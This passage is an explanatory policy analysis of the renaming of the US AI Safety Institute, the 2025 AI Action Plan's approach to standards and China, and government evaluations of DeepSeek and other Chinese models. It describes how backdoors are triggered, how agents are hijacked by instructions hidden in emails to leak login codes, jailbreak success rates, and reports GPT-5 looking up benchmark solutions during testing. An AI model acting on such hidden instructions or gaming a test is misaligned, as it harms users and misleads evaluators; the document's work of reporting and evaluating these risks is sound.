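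The center was to coordinate this work with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. The old institute's joint task force had already done much of this. Under Biden's memorandum, other agencies also had to send the institute the results of their AI safety tests within 30 days.

### Foreign systems, foreign rules and "dominance"

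Most of the additions to the list concern other countries. The center was to assess the capabilities of American and "adversary" AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and "the state of international AI competition". The old institute had compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet only with other American models, and Biden's memorandum did not require it to assess the country's rivals. Assessing foreign systems' capabilities is a natural extension of model testing, because a tester can run the same coding problems on a Chinese model as on an American one. Tracking adoption and competition is closer to market research or intelligence work.

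DeepSeek helps explain the demand for such information, because officials who want to know whether export controls are slowing Chinese developers need a reliable measure of how far behind those developers are. The department named the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, as the center's only partner bureau within Commerce outside NIST. By January 2026, the House Science Committee (2026) described the center as testing the most advanced American and foreign models.

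The center was also to look for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. A coding model might write sound programs until a certain phrase appears in the request, and then insert a security hole. The old institute did related work when it used jailbreaks to look for weaknesses in American models, but the developers wanted to fix those flaws. A flaw that the developer has planted is harder to find, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger can run thousands of prompts without hitting it. A test that finds no backdoor therefore doesn't prove that the model has none. Political influence is easier to measure, since a tester can ask many models the same sensitive questions and compare the answers.

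The two administrations also treated American models differently. Biden's memorandum directed the institute to test whether frontier models, whoever made them, could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior". The 2025 task list mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only in connection with adversaries' systems, although the department also promised, more generally, to identify threats in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad".

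The center was also to represent American interests abroad and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described this as a new international focus. The closest the old institute had come to this was talking to allied countries about a level playing field for companies operating globally. Lutnick named no foreign law, but the obvious candidate was the EU's AI Act, whose duties for developers of general-purpose models were due to apply from August 2025.

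This gave the center two roles that can conflict. It would test American companies' models for dangers and also argue abroad against rules for the same companies. If the center found that an American model gave real help with biological weapons, a foreign regulator could cite the finding as a reason for stricter rules, so the center would have a motive to play it down or keep it private. Nothing in the statement suggests officials intended this, but they did not say how the center should keep the two roles separate.

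Finally, the center was to work with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory "to ensure U.S. dominance of international AI standards". The old institute had pursued American influence through alliances. In 2023 the Commerce Department told it to "align and coordinate" with similar institutes in partner countries. In May 2024, Lutnick's predecessor Gina Raimondo said she wanted the rules for AI "written by societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. That description hardly included China, but it allowed other countries to help the United States write the rules.

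The center could not ensure dominance in a committee like SC 42, where American proposals need support from other countries, whose delegates may resent that aim. But the goal does fit with the task of resisting foreign regulation. Under World Trade Organization rules on technical regulations, international standards that follow American practice would make it easier for American products to satisfy foreign regulations.

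### Missing tasks and the meaning of "security"

The department's June statement uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. It omits several of the institute's old tasks, including authenticating AI-generated content, which Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, had made a priority in 2024. That work included watermarks that help people tell synthetic material from real. The statement also leaves out the test environments that the institute was supposed to provide for outside researchers, and it does not mention academia, civil society or the international network of safety institutes.

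The new list does not ban the work it omits. On discrimination and privacy, it mostly removed plans, since that work had not gone far. For example, Biden's memorandum had asked for tests on both, but the evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet published only a month later covered neither.

The department used "security" in two senses without defining it. One was how well AI systems themselves resist attack and manipulation. The other was national security, including whether someone could use an AI system to attack the United States. Both usually involve an enemy, and the center's later work followed the same pattern. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* refers to protecting companies from "AI security risks, including malicious cyber actors".

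Biden's officials also used "safety" to cover accidents. If a hospital's model misses tumours more often in one group of patients than in another, and nobody has attacked or misused it, the failure is a safety problem but falls outside the center's list. Paulo Carvão, a Harvard fellow and former IBM executive, made a similar distinction the day after the announcement. He said security concerns the technical and operational side of AI, while safety can extend to its effects on society, which he described as "clearly out of fashion under the current administration".

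Safety and security overlap a good deal. A jailbreak that extracts instructions for a weapon is a failure of both. In 2024 NIST presented its jailbreak tests of Anthropic's model as safety research, and in 2025 both the center and the companies described the same kind of work as security.

### Lutnick's complaint about national security

In the statement, Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He gave no example, and the institute would be a poor one because it had no power over companies.

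Other Biden policies fit the complaint better. The reporting requirement that lapsed in January had relied on a law about defence supplies. The Biden administration had also cited national security to justify its worldwide limits on exports of advanced AI chips, which Lutnick's department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind. The institute was not responsible for either policy. The charge of censorship is harder to match to any policy. Biden's memorandum said the institute's tests should, where appropriate, look for risks to rights including freedom of expression.

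"Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," Lutnick said, and he promised that AI systems would remain "secure to our national security standards". Carvão called this language "somewhat contradictory". Lutnick may have meant that the government would look for threats to national security without restricting companies. That policy is coherent, but the institute was already following it in 2024. Lutnick did not say what the national security standards were or what would happen to a model that failed to meet them.

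National security had been one of several reasons for testing AI models under Biden, but it was almost the only one in Lutnick's list. The new center therefore relied more heavily than the old institute on national security, a justification that Lutnick said others had abused.

### Continuity or a change of priorities

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Its president, Brad Carson, pointed to the center's work on security vulnerabilities, model evaluation and the risks of domestic and foreign models, according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The news site FedScoop also judged the center's primary role to be "more or less the same" in *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*.

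The relief is understandable, since abolition had been a real possibility. When layoffs threatened the institute in February, Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, argued in Fortune that eliminating it "would do nothing to make U.S. AI companies more competitive". Carson was also asking Congress to give the center enough money and authority, which is easier to do if both parties support its mission.

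Carvão saw a change of priorities, but his first response was partly favourable. He thought the center kept some of the institute's core objectives, and he liked its emphasis on standards and AI diplomacy. He wanted Congress to fund it permanently and write its mission into law, with input from a wider group. He questioned whether security would be "enough for a safe future".

A month later he was much more critical. In *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) described a turn away from long-term risk reduction and public accountability, towards "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". They also argued that the government was ignoring civil society. They had analysed 10,068 public comments on the planned AI Action Plan and found that 41% of submissions from big technology companies supported faster development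 with fewer restraints, while close to 94% of civil society respondents focused on the public interest, responsible AI and safety. These figures are useful evidence of what organized groups wanted, but weaker evidence of what the general public wanted, because the respondents chose to write in and were commenting on the action plan before the center was announced.

ARI's reading fits the center's routine work. A tester who spent 2024 checking whether models could help with hacking or biology could have continued this work, often with the same companies. Carvão and colleagues contrast the old institute's broad commitment to safety with the center's narrow focus on security, but they somewhat exaggerate the difference, because the institute's published tests were already narrow.

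Their reading fits the center's purposes better. The institute's 2024 vision put the science of AI safety first, and the new list did not mention it. The additions are stronger evidence. Nobody had asked the old institute to defend American companies against foreign regulators or to secure dominance over standards, and both tasks serve commercial and diplomatic aims that have little to do with whether a model is dangerous. The testing program survived largely intact, but inside an organization with a different purpose. How much the new purpose mattered would depend on what the center did when a test result was bad for an American company.

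### Britain's renaming

Britain had already made a similar but smaller change. On 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech in Paris, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that Britain's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute's work "won't change". It would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It gained a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

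Kyle (2025) explained the decision ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that other programmes in his department would deal with bias. He also warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the country could not ignore this. Britain thus continued to treat AI acting on its own as a risk, whereas Lutnick's department left autonomy off its list.

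Kyle told the British institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", without a separate category for adversaries' systems. He did not ask it to fight foreign regulation or to win control of international standards. His announcement also included an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and for economic growth, but a separate Sovereign AI unit handled that, so the institute did not have to promote the companies it was testing.

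Some critics still thought the new name signalled a change for the worse. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, pointed to the institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence, where the models' cyber vulnerabilities could threaten national security. ARI was as relaxed about the British change as it later was about the American one. Carson said that security and safety "go hand in hand" and that the work had to continue whatever the institute was called, according to MacKenzie in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*.

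The two bodies kept working together under their new names. In July 2026 they jointly tested the cyber capabilities of a Chinese model, Kimi K3, as Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, noted in a letter to Lutnick (Khanna, 2026).

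## July 2025: what the AI Action Plan says about standards and China

On 23 July 2025, a day after Trump's deadline, his advisers published the action plan he had ordered in January. Michael Kratsios and David Sacks signed it with Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and acting national security adviser. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has three "pillars": innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

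*America's AI Action Plan* states its theory of standards in its second sentence: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". An ecosystem is the chips, models, applications and users that grow up around a technology. On this theory, a country gains control of standards by winning customers. The 2023 strategy had put more weight on research and on attending standards committees. The plan's diplomacy pillar says the United States must spread its AI systems, computing hardware and standards "throughout the world".

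### Six bodies, three complaints and one instruction

The AI Action Plan discusses China's role in standards under the heading "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", which contains one paragraph and one recommendation. The White House wrote that many international bodies had proposed frameworks for governing AI or strategies for developing it, and named six of these bodies.

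| Body | Main work | Is China a member? | Writes AI standards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | General diplomacy | Yes | Only through agencies such as the ITU |
| OECD | Economic policy, mostly for rich countries | No | No, but it issues AI principles |
| G7 | Summits of rich democracies | No | No |
| G20 | Summits of large economies | Yes | No |
| ITU | Telecommunications | Yes | Yes |
| ICANN | Internet domain names | It has no member states, but China sits on its government advisory committee | No |

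The list does not fit the heading well. China does not belong to the OECD or the G7, and of the bodies named, only the ITU writes AI standards as part of its regular work. The list does not name ISO or IEC, whose joint committee SC 42 writes the general AI standards, and includes them only under "and others".

The White House then complained that "too many of these efforts" had one of three faults, the first being that they called for burdensome regulations. None of the six bodies can regulate an American AI company directly, so such calls matter mainly when governments write them into their own laws.

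The AI Action Plan says that other efforts had produced vague "codes of conduct" that promoted "cultural agendas" at odds with American values. It doesn't identify a code. The most obvious candidate is the G7's October 2023 code for developers of advanced AI, which the United States helped to write under President Biden. The plan doesn't define "cultural agendas" either, though elsewhere it objects to diversity programmes and "radical climate dogma".

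The remaining complaint is the only one about China. The White House wrote that Chinese companies had influenced some of the efforts while "attempting to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance". This closely matches the 2019 Financial Times report on proposals that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom made to the ITU, but the White House named no company, proposal or date. None of the plan's 30 footnotes is in the diplomacy pillar. The word "attempting" also leaves open whether any Chinese company succeeded.

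The complaints about regulation and codes of conduct apply more to America's allies, especially in Europe, than to China. A diplomat who followed this passage would spend much of the time arguing with friendly governments, whose votes the United States needs against Chinese proposals.

The only action the White House recommended was for the State and Commerce departments to use the US position in diplomatic and standards bodies to "vigorously advocate" for approaches to AI governance that promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". It did not ask them to leave any of these bodies or keep Chinese companies out of them.

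The choice of departments makes sense for the ITU, where the State Department leads the US delegation. It works less well for SC 42, where ANSI casts the US vote and companies supply many of the experts. The passage does not mention ANSI, industry, or how officials should persuade companies to send more engineers to meetings.

The plan's passage on standards and China contains no target, budget or deadline, and names no committee where the United States wants to win a vote or a chair. The 2023 strategy was also short on targets, but it proposed some practical help, including quicker visas and training for small companies. The 2025 plan is more specific on other subjects. For example, it asks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to bring federal agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to discuss model testing. It also makes seven recommendations on export controls and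 related protections, one of which warns against relying solely on "multilateral treaty bodies". The number of recommendations is only a rough measure of priority, but it suggests that the administration expected more from restricting technology than from winning arguments in committees.

Few outsiders commented on the passage. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* called the aim of countering China in these bodies "good and welcome", with a reservation about the State Department. It was more critical of how the plan treated other countries, which it thought the White House described largely as potential customers or "obstacles to be brought into compliance".

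### What legal force the plan has

The plan is not a law. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* describes its contents as "nonbinding policy goals", and AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, notes that the plan applies mainly to the government rather than to private companies.

Federal agencies answer to the president, however, and they have treated the recommendations as instructions. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) calls the plan a "federal directive." The president's authority is not enough when an agency needs money from Congress or the agreement of someone outside the government. Standards committees are an extreme case because most of their decision-makers work for foreign governments, foreign standards bodies or companies.

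Trump also turned parts of the plan into executive orders, which do bind agencies. He signed three on the day it came out, on exporting American AI, permits for data centres, and "ideological bias" in the models the government buys. None dealt with the work of the international standards bodies.

Stephenson, Langevin and colleagues (2025) wrote in *What's Progress and What's Not in the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, a piece for the Federation of American Scientists, that the plan would "remain aspirational without funding, proper staffing, and clear timelines". They pointed out that the administration was cutting budgets and staff across the government while asking agencies to do more.

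A year later, the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked all 103 recommendations against public evidence. As of 27 August 2026, it counted seven as complete, 54 as partly implemented and nine as in progress, and could not verify the other 33. It found the most progress on recommendations that a department could satisfy by publishing something, and less on those that needed construction, money from Congress, or agreement from companies and foreign governments. Its discussion of the diplomacy pillar covers exports and security but not the recommendation on international bodies, which sets no target and so would have been hard to score.

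### Revising the Risk Management Framework

In its most specific instruction on standards, the White House told NIST to remove misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. In March, NIST had already dropped misinformation from the terms it offered its research partners. The new instruction went further because it applied to a published document that companies were using.

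It isn't obvious how much text NIST would have to change. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) warns in the summary that AI systems without proper controls can "amplify, perpetuate, or exacerbate inequitable or undesirable outcomes". NIST could keep that sentence if the instruction covers only the phrase "diversity, equity and inclusion", but if it covers any concern about unequal treatment, NIST would have to delete the sentence and decide what to do about fairness, one of the framework's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The summary also mentions sustainability and "our planet" but not climate change, so it is unclear whether those passages would have to change.

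More than a year later, NIST was still revising its *AI Risk Management Framework*. In June 2026 it stated on its main web page about the framework that version 1.0 "is being revised", and in August, on the page for the 2023 framework, it still described a new version as "in progress". No revised version appears to have come out by early December. NIST did keep building on version 1.0, and in April 2026 it published a concept note for a companion guide to trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

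The framework has even kept its name despite a change in official vocabulary. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but the order left the definitions in existing laws unchanged, as Dickey explained in *AI by any other name* (2026). The next day, NIST updated its topic page, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), which still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework".

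The delay may stem from how NIST writes guidance. For the framework's first version, it asked the public for information, held three workshops and invited comments on a concept paper and two drafts. If NIST repeats that process, many commenters will probably defend the subjects the White House wants removed, but without it the framework would lose some of the openness that persuaded companies and foreign governments to take it seriously. Lutnick had told the Senate that he wanted the world to follow American standards, and a framework edited to suit one administration would be harder to promote abroad.

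Stephenson and colleagues objected to the deletions themselves. They called bias in AI "a proven, measurable phenomenon" that affects healthcare, housing and hiring, and can also harm rural communities. They thought failing to address bias would reduce public trust and slow the adoption that the administration wanted, and that removing references to climate change would make it harder to manage the growing energy and resource use of large AI systems.

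The White House answers, in effect, that AI should pursue "objective truth rather than social engineering agendas". That is a reasonable goal for a chatbot answering a question about history, but it has less to do with unequal error rates in a medical model, which are a defect. The deletions may do little damage, because the framework is voluntary and a company can keep using version 1.0. But a company that adopted the fairness guidance only to please federal customers would have less reason to keep following it.

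### Testing models for propaganda and weapons risks

The same part of the plan told the center to study whether frontier models from China followed "Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", and to publish the results "as appropriate". The White House was therefore asking NIST to test Chinese models for one foreign party's propaganda while also asking it to stop referring to misinformation in general.

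The two instructions conflict less than they seem to, because the administration objected to the US government judging what Americans say, while the tests concern what a foreign government makes its companies suppress. But the results would not mean much unless the center also put the same questions to American models, which the plan doesn't ask it to do. A Chinese model that avoids a fifth of political questions looks heavily censored if American models answer nearly all of them, but fairly ordinary if they also avoid a fifth. The center published its first results in September 2025.

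The White House asked the center to lead tests of American models for national security risks, together with the developers. The risks included cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, as in Lutnick's June list, but also radiological and nuclear weapons and explosives. A separate recommendation repeated Lutnick's instructions on backdoors and foreign influence almost word for word.

The plan also gives a new reason for testing American models. Because the United States leads in AI, it says, the risks in American models are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. An official with no interest in AI safety could accept this argument, since testing American models would help predict what Chinese models will be able to do. The argument holds only if the United States stays ahead and abilities spread from American models to Chinese ones.

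The plan also goes beyond the June statement by calling for a research programme on interpretability (understanding how a model arrives at its outputs), on controlling AI systems and on making them resistant to attack. The White House admitted that developers "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", and that this makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would lead the programme, working with the center and the National Science Foundation. Much of this is what the AI Safety Institute would have called safety research. Stephenson and colleagues, who disliked the changes to the risk framework, welcomed both this programme and the plan's approach to national security risks.

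### Open-weight models as standards

In the plan, the White House also presented open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, as a way to set standards. It wrote that they "could become global standards in some areas of business" and in academic research, and that they therefore have "geostrategic value". This is a claim about de facto standards, which arise through widespread use without a committee vote. For example, a university might teach its students on one family of free models. The students would write software for those models and take it to their employers, and other developers would add tools that work with it. After a few years, switching to a different family would mean redoing a lot of work.

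In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 showed that a leading family of open models could be Chinese. The AI Action Plan called for "leading open models founded on American values" but left the decision to release a model openly with its developer. Its recommendations on open models were mostly about making computing power cheaper and easier to get for start-ups and researchers, who often cannot afford the long contracts that large cloud companies require.

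By August 2026, according to the Wilson Center, a federal programme that shares computing resources had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, but the government had not created the financial market for computing power that the plan proposed. American companies also disagreed about whether to promote open models. The Wilson Center described Anthropic as an "ardent opponent" of open models, which its chief executive considers inherently unsafe, while Nvidia and others formed an alliance to promote them. The government can do little about this disagreement because it leaves the choice to developers.

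### Standards for use at home

In the international passage, the White House treated other people's standards and codes largely as obstacles, but it saw a need for standards at home. It blamed the slow adoption of AI in sectors such as healthcare partly on "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". A hospital that doesn't know how to check a diagnostic model, for example, may well decide not to buy one. The White House asked NIST to bring companies, agencies and academics together to develop national standards for healthcare, energy and agriculture.

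NIST produced a lot of related work over the following year, mostly drafts and reports. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes one of the drafts, a four-stage method that organizations can use to design their own tests.

| Recommendation in the plan | Related NIST work by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Help federal agencies run their own AI evaluations | Draft method for building customized tests, open for comment from August to October 2026 (ANSI) |
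| Include AI in standards for responding to cyber incidents | Workshop with more than 400 participants in May 2026 and a report in November (NIST) |
| Create technical standards for high-security AI data centres | Draft analysis of threats and security gaps, with basic recommendations (Wilson Center) |

The report on incidents has its origins in cybersecurity, but it covers harms from misuse, malfunction and "unintended actions" as well as attacks on AI systems. Accidents were therefore back on NIST's agenda in 2026, after having no clear place in Lutnick's list of tasks for the center.

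### The case for competing over standards, and its weak points

The White House never set out its argument about standards and China in one place. Put together from different parts of the plan, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Standards influence which products sell and which values those products carry.
2. China uses standards work to its own advantage.
3. The United States must therefore compete with China for influence over standards.

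The commercial half of the opening premise is well supported. Procurement rules, patents and World Trade Organization law can turn a voluntary document into an advantage for companies whose products already comply. But if the plan is right that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the standards, then standards result from market success, and the time diplomats spend at the ITU hardly matters.

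Standards also seem to influence markets. A company may dominate the world market and still lose a tender in a country that has adopted a different ITU standard as policy. But this makes committee work important only in some markets, mostly in countries that write few rules of their own.

The claim about values is harder to assess. Much of the work on AI standards concerns definitions and test methods, such as procedures for measuring a neural network's error rate, in which it is hard to identify an ideology. Surveillance is the example that best supports the White House's claim. If a standard for city cameras requires the system to store every face in a searchable form, a city that buys standard equipment gets that ability even if it didn't want it. Local law still determines whether the police may run the searches, so the standard would matter most where that law is weak.

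China's government says openly that it wants its companies to lead in writing international standards. That doesn't show it has gained much influence, and the documents leaked in 2019 concerned only proposals. The US government has the same ambition. In June, Lutnick's Commerce Department told its Center for AI Standards and Innovation to ensure American "dominance" of AI standards.

Those who worry about China can answer that the Chinese state directs its standards effort, while ANSI has to find a common position among competing companies. Their human rights objection to surveillance standards also doesn't depend on how the United States behaves. However, showing that China has benefited would require evidence of how many Chinese proposals became standards and whether foreign buyers chose Chinese products because of them. Neither the 2023 strategy nor the 2025 plan contains that evidence.

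Competing would be difficult in practice because the United States needs other countries' votes in SC 42. The White House offered American technology to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", but a government that wants to buy from both the United States and China may prefer a standard that belongs to neither. The Atlantic Council's criticism is relevant because countries that Washington treats as customers have no particular reason to vote with it.

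The United States and China can also both gain from the same standard. If American and Chinese companies test robustness in the same way, each can sell in the other's markets without paying for a second set of tests. Rejecting a sound proposal because it came from China would give up that benefit.

The United States can compete with China over standards without rejecting every Chinese proposal. An American engineer who brings a better draft is competing, and the committee gets a better standard. If Americans stay away, other people write the text. This modest case for taking part holds even if China has gained little so far, and it is close to what the Biden administration wanted. Opposing Chinese influence regardless of what a proposal says needs much better evidence than the White House gave.

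### Does a race justify lighter regulation?

The administration's argument about standards is part of a larger argument about competition. The White House wrote that the United States must innovate faster than its competitors and "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) summarized the message as "regulation must not stifle innovation". Business groups welcomed the plan, including the Business Roundtable, which backed its efforts to help American businesses "accelerate AI innovation and adoption" in a reaction posted on the American Presidency Project's website.

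Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice": giving up safety rules in order to win a race. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that AI is a matter of national security, and asks whether deregulation makes a country safer. It would do so only if three assumptions held:

- **A lead lasts.** Abiri argues that it doesn't, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.
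- **Rules slow companies down a lot.** Abiri replies that well-designed rules reduce uncertainty and can encourage investment.
- **Going faster brings more security than the rules would have.** Abiri thinks the opposite, since unregulated AI could help adversaries to spread propaganda and small groups to make biological weapons, and could eventually escape human control.

The evidence on how much rules hold companies back is the thinnest of these. Abiri acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation is about environmental rules. A 2017 review found that such rules generally had small effects on competitiveness, but a car factory that has to cut its emissions is in a different position from an AI developer whose product may be out of date within months.

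The shrinking gap can also support either side. If a lead lasts only a few months, it seems unwise to give up lasting protections to gain it. But if abilities spread that quickly, strict rules in the United States will only briefly delay a dangerous ability, because a developer elsewhere will soon release a model that has it. That is a reason to prefer rules shared by several countries, including China, over either deregulation or purely national regulation.

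In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) see three dangers in a race to build AI that surpasses humans at almost everything: the United States might lose, the competition might lead to war, and humanity might lose control of the technology. They also argue that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If they are right, the United States could start the race by hurrying to win it, because each country tends to read the other's precautions as threats. Supporters of the plan can fairly reply that China's intentions could change faster than Washington could respond.

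The AI Action Plan, which the White House released in July 2025, mostly describes a race to sell, adopt and standardize AI. Being careful can be an advantage in that race, because buyers of medical or military systems want to know that somebody has tested them. The plan would also remove only "unnecessary" barriers, let states pass "prudent laws", and keep the testing of frontier models.

The disagreement is therefore about which rules are unnecessary, and the White House gave no test for deciding. Stephenson and colleagues objected for this reason to the proposal to limit federal AI funding for states whose rules might "hinder the effectiveness" of the money. They thought the wording was vague enough for the administration to block almost any state law it disliked.

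Voluntary standards can spread good practice without slowing anyone who has a good reason to do things differently, which makes them look like a compromise. They work best when following them costs little or wins customers. But a developer is most tempted to skip an expensive test when it believes it is months from losing its lead, and nobody can require the test under a voluntary standard.

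## September 2025 to June 2026: the government tests Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation published its first evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025, ten weeks after the AI Action Plan directed it to look for Chinese Communist Party propaganda in them. It chose DeepSeek, whose R1 model had alarmed investors and Congress at the start of the year, and tested for much more than propaganda. By July 2026 it had also published results for models from two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the first report made clear "that American AI dominates". The data support a narrower claim, and some of the results were out of date within months.

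### How the center tested DeepSeek

The center compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the center used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring the answers. Some were public, and the center had built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

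Ticong (2025) pointed out in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that the center could run DeepSeek's models on its own machines, instead of sending prompts to DeepSeek's service, because the models are open-weight. The results therefore describe the models and don't cover DeepSeek's app or its servers in China, which prompted the House China committee's complaint about Americans' data.

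The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every test. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where NIST wrote that the American model solved "over 20% more tasks". That percentage is relative to DeepSeek's score. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real problems from public software projects, Opus 4 solved 66.7% and DeepSeek V3.1 solved 54.8%, a difference of about 12 percentage points. CAISI listed the main scores again in December, next to those of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking.

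| Test (% correct) | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
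| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

Lutnick said DeepSeek was "trailing far behind", which fits the cyber results but not MMLU-Pro, where V3.1 came within about a point of the leader. V3.1 also beat Opus 4 on three of the eight tests and gpt-oss, the only American open-weight model in the comparison, on six. GPT-5 accounted for much of the American lead. A company choosing among these models for one to run on its own servers had good reason to pick V3.1, unless it mostly cared about hacking tasks.

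GPT-5's score on Cybench, a cyber benchmark, may also be slightly too high. When NIST checked transcripts of the runs for cheating, it found three instances in which GPT-5 had looked up the solution online, and none for R1 or R1-0528. Cybench has 40 tasks, so removing those solutions would lower GPT-5's score by at most 7.5 points and leave it far ahead.

### What the tasks cost

DeepSeek was known for being cheap. To test this, the center compared the cost of completing the same tasks with V3.1 and with GPT-5-mini, a small American model that performed at a similar level. GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average over 13 benchmarks. Cost per task is a better measure than the list price per token (the fragment of text by which developers bill), because a model with a low token price can still be expensive to use if it needs more text or more attempts.

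The result covers a single pair of models, and Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* notes that the full report acknowledged the limits of the pairing. Some press coverage misstated the result. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* (2025) said that DeepSeek's models cost 35% more, but if one model costs 35% less than another, such as $65 instead of $100, the more expensive one costs 54% more.

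The center's earlier finding on cost no longer held seven months later, in April 2026, when it compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that was about as capable and not much more expensive per token. On the tasks both models solved, V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, costing between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini (CAISI (2026)). DeepSeek charged more than twice as much as OpenAI for new input but only about a fifth as much for input already stored on its servers. V4 would therefore tend to do better on cost in long tasks where an agent rereads the same files at every step, because much of that input is already stored.

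The center put the reversal among its key findings. That counts against the charge that it only publishes results that favour American companies.

### Hijacked agents and jailbroken chatbots

The security tests produced the most dramatic numbers. Some of them tested agents, which are models that use tools such as email and files to carry out a task. Agents read text written by strangers, who can hide instructions in it. For example, when a user asks an agent to summarize their email, one of the messages may tell the agent to send the user's login codes to an outside address.

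The center already had a method for testing whether agents could be hijacked, built on AgentDojo, a public testing framework. According to NIST, each scenario pairs a legitimate task from the user with a malicious one hidden in the data, and the attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. In the DeepSeek evaluation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials, all in a simulated environment. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as agents running on American frontier models.

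The center tested jailbreaks separately. In these tests, the user is the attacker, and the tester records how often the model complies with an openly malicious request that uses a known jailbreak technique.

A ratio such as "12 times" is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. The table gives rates for jailbreaks from NIST, for phishing from Daily Security Review, and for the rest from Ticong.

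| Behaviour | DeepSeek model | American models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complied with malicious requests under a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% | about 12 |
| Tried to send out login codes when hijacked | 37% (R1) | 4% | about 9 |
| Wrote phishing emails when hijacked | 48% (V3.1) | 0% (leading model) | undefined |
| Repeated party narratives, in Chinese | 12% (V3.1) | 2–3% | 4 to 6 |
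| Repeated party narratives, in English | 5% (V3.1) | 2–3% | about 2 |

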